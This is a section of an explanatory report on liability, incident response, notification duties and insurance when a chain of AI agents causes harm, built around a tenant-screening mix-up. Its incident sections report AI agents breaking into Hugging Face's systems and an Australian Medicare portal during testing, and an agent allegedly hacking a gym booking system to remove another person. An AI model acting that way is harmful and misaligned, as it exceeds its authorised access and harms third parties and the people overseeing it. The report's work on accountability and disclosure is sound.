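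Replacing personal data with hashes does not always hide it. Sixty years contain only about 22,000 possible birth dates, so a computer can hash each one almost instantly and see which matches. Adding a long random number to the data before hashing prevents this. But a hash can only prove that a surviving copy is genuine, so somebody still has to keep the original data for as long as an applicant might make a claim. *Auditable Agents* suggests redaction, encryption and selective recording, but says it has not resolved the conflict between keeping full records and the legal duty to keep as little personal data as possible.

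A company may prefer not to keep evidence against itself. If C logged which details matched, the log would show that it had returned thousands of records based on a surname and a date of birth. C could avoid creating that evidence by not logging the details, and no method could then recover them.

A shared record helps when someone later destroys evidence. In Audita, deleting a message makes the finding less precise but does not clear anyone, and the system reports whose message is missing. A shared record would not force C to record how its rule works, but B's own copies would still show that C had returned the wrong person's record, which may be enough for B to win its claim.

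L could also add a contract term making any company that cannot produce its handover record bear the loss, much as EU courts can presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. C would then have a reason to keep good records, because it has to decide what to log before it knows which matches are wrong. Most of L's refusals do not involve a mix-up, and C could use its log to clear itself in a dispute over any of those.

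So far, the law does little to require such records. The logging duty in the EU's AI Act is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest, although Du and Chen describe the duty as already in force. Until then, whether anyone can trace a mix-up to C depends largely on which records B agreed to keep.

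## After harm: finding the operator, telling those affected and paying

Suppose an applicant calls L to say that the unpaid rent in their file belongs to someone else. The officer compares the addresses and agrees. L now knows about one mix-up, but not which company caused it or how many other people L has wrongly refused. Meanwhile, about forty new applications a day go through the same agents.

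### The order of work

L has six things to do:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its access.
2. Preserve the records.
3. Identify whose agent caused the harm.
4. Tell the other companies in the chain and the people harmed.
5. Compensate those people.
6. Recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Stopping the harm comes first because it is still going on. L can keep accepting tenants and hold back only the refusals that rest on outside records. But L has a contract only with A, so it must ask A to make B block C. A will answer sooner if the contract names a contact and a deadline. A2A lets a client ask a remote agent to cancel a task but does not guarantee that the task will stop. Whoever issued the agent's tokens or passwords should cancel them too, since they still work after the agent stops.

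Staff may hesitate to stop something valuable because of one alarm. By default, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts about its models, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Preserving records comes before repairs because a repair can destroy evidence. In early July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt an internal server after an outage, and the rebuild wiped messages that its agents had been leaving there for one another. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the messages. OpenAI could still study its records of what the agents had done, but L has no such records. L should immediately ask A to keep everything about the application and to pass the request on to B and C.

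The applicant can be told and paid before L has identified C. They need to know that the record was wrong, and can learn later whose software made the mistake. L should also ask C, through A and B, to correct the match. Otherwise the next landlord who uses C may refuse the same person.

### Finding an agent's operator

L can follow its contracts from A to B, whose records may name C, but a victim with no link to the chain can't do that. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had closed the way in, revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to the police. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours. But the company did not know whose agents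 they were, or even which model they ran on.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it was the operator and that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

Hugging Face therefore depended on OpenAI to notice the incident and admit to it. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), no law required OpenAI to disclose it. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

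OpenAI could also have noticed sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent misbehaving in late May, and the company later admitted it had been slow to act on early warnings. It also says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face if the company had applied it to these tests.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

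In June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says that the agent saw no personal health records. The government heard nothing for twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, and the contrast with Hugging Face is large:

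| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | From about 11 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Did the victim notice by itself? | Yes, within days | No |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Time between knowing and telling | About a day | At least 29 days |

OpenAI was much quicker when the victim had already gone public. Two cases are too few to show that this was the reason, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of past runs. But most people harmed through a chain of agents don't know that anything has happened, just as Medicare didn't.

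Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. If L wants its suppliers to report errors, it needs an address that somebody reads every day.

### Who has a legal duty to tell whom

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority.

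Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A mix-up that broke data protection law might count as such a breach. But both articles concern high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before the rules for those systems start in December 2027. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

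DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, sets shorter deadlines. A bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must tell them without undue delay. This duty may not cover someone the bank wrongly refused, because they may never have become a client. A wrong answer from software that is otherwise running normally may not count as an incident either, because DORA concerns events that compromise a firm's systems.

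Data protection law separately requires organisations to report breaches. C sent B a stranger's record, which could count as an unauthorised disclosure of the stranger's data. Oddly, if anyone were entitled to a notice, it would probably be the stranger.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Would the refused applicant hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Authority; the deployer also tells the provider | No |
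| AI Act, most powerful models | Model developer | AI Office | No |
| DORA | Financial firm | Regulator and affected clients | Only as a client of the firm |
| Data protection law | Company in charge of the data | Authority, and people at high risk | Probably not |

All these duties also depend on a company realising that something has gone wrong. In the tenant chain, that seldom happens until an applicant complains. Even after L knows, it has a financial reason to keep quiet, because it could owe another €400,000 if it found and told the fifty wrongly refused applicants who had not brought claims.

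An outsider may not suspect that an agent was involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. That person would probably have blamed the gym.

American law on tenant screening has a better rule. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report must say so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy, learn the sources of the information and dispute mistakes. The refusal triggers this duty, so it applies even when no company knows about the error. In the EU, applicants can find out what data L holds about them and where it came from, but only if they think to ask. L could copy the American rule by naming B and C in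 every refusal that rests on their work, if A and B pass on the names.

### What OpenAI accepted, and what followed

OpenAI accepted that its models had broken into Hugging Face and that the incident "should never have occurred". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He did not sue, but he asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published a technical report a month later and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that helps defenders use its models. Its August account of the incident doesn't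 mention any payment.

On 29 September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in California under the state's unfair competition law. The group says the incident forced it to divert work and resources. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The order would not bring Hugging Face any money. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and may bring their own cases.

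In Australia, OpenAI apologised in September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that its models entered government websites without authorisation and that the company should have responded better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He promised to notify victims immediately in future and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also supported mandatory reporting. OpenAI offered to help with Australia's cyber defences, but Pearlman mentions no payment.

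The Australian government's response mostly concerns future incidents. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It will also examine a possible offence of failing to prevent such incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027.

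Both victims had unusual advantages. Hugging Face could investigate an attack itself and get its demands into the news, and Australia can write new laws. An applicant with a refusal letter can do none of these things, and an apology and a promise to improve are worth much less to them than €8,000.

### Paying first and recovering later

L should pay the applicant before it settles its dispute with A, as in the pay-first model that IMDA's group considered. It can also offer something better than money, such as the next suitable flat, which would stop the applicant's hotel bills from growing.

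But L should tell its insurer before it makes an offer. Liability policies commonly forbid a customer to admit liability or settle a claim without the insurer's consent, and they require prompt notice of anything that might lead to a claim. L can still tell the applicant at once that the record was wrong, because that is a fact about the record and leaves open whether L owes compensation.

To recover the money, L needs to notify A within any time limit in their contract and keep proof of what it paid and why. If L pays far more than an applicant could have won in court, A may refuse to cover the difference.

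L may not need to know how C's software works to show that somebody was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A record with somebody else's first name and addresses on it is similar evidence against C. But even if L proves everything, L can recover only €60,000 because of A's liability cap, and bears the other €340,000 itself.

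### What ordinary insurance leaves out

L might expect its existing insurance to cover that. Many business policies have no wording on AI, so whether they cover its mistakes depends on their general terms. Insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. They apply to *general liability* insurance, which covers claims for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. One exclusion removes all of this cover for harm arising from generative AI, another removes only the part that includes defamation, and the third is for separate policies on products and completed work.

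L would lose less from these exclusions than it might fear, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses such as a higher rent. For those, L needs professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Some insurers want broader exclusions in these policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted one that applies to any use of AI.

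A narrower exclusion, limited to generative AI, could lead to a dispute over which system in the chain caused the refusal. C's rule for matching names is ordinary software, not generative AI. But A's assistant runs on a language model and wrote the recommendation, so an insurer could say that the refusal arose from generative AI. L would then need B's records to show its own insurer where the mistake began.

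### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% in that assessment to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, covers losses from agents' failures, such as fabricated answers and leaked data. It ties the cover to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires an outside audit and repeated testing.

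These conditions are a problem for L. If the policy pays only when performance gets worse, it will not cover C's mix-ups, because C has confused one person in a hundred from the start. An insurer that wants to test the whole chain also needs B and C to cooperate, and L has no contract with either. The insurer could submit planted applicants, as L can, but it would probably charge more for what it could not examine.

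The larger difficulty is that L loses the €340,000 every year, which makes it more a recurring cost than a risk. An insurer that knew about it would have to charge at least €340,000 plus its own expenses. If L concealed the known fault, the insurer could refuse to pay. L therefore has to reduce the loss before it can insure what remains.

By the earlier estimate, an identity check at B would cost €10,000 a year and cut the claims against L to €40,000. Because that amount is below A's cap, L can recover all of it if L proves that A broke their contract.

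B's check could still fail. If an update disabled it and nobody noticed for a year, the hundred mix-ups would return, and L would again bear €340,000. If that happens about once in twenty years, the average cost is €17,000 a year, and an insurer might cover it for €25,000. L would then spend about €35,000 a year on checks and premiums to avoid most of a loss that now costs it €340,000 a year.

### One fault, a thousand claims

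That price assumes that L and other companies don't tend to have bad years at the same time. Suppose the insurer sells the same policy to 1,000 letting companies and collects €25 million a year in premiums. If their checks fail independently, about fifty companies claim in an average year, which costs the insurer €17 million. The premiums would cover 73 claims, and the insurer would rarely receive more.

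Now suppose that all 1,000 companies depend on B. In nineteen years out of twenty, nobody claims. In the other year, one faulty update causes 1,000 claims at once, totalling €340 million. The average is still €17 million a year, but the insurer needs almost fourteen years' premiums in one year, and it may go bankrupt before it has collected them.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. This danger is greater for agents than for most products because so many agents run on the same few models, and a supplier can change the software for all its customers on the same day.

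Insurers can respond by limiting the total they pay for any one event that affects many customers, as some already do for cyber attacks. With a limit of €100 million, each of the 1,000 companies would receive €100,000, and L would have to pay the other €240,000 itself. L should therefore ask whether its policy has such a limit. The insurer can set a sensible limit only if it knows which of its customers depend on B or C, and many of those customers have never heard of either.
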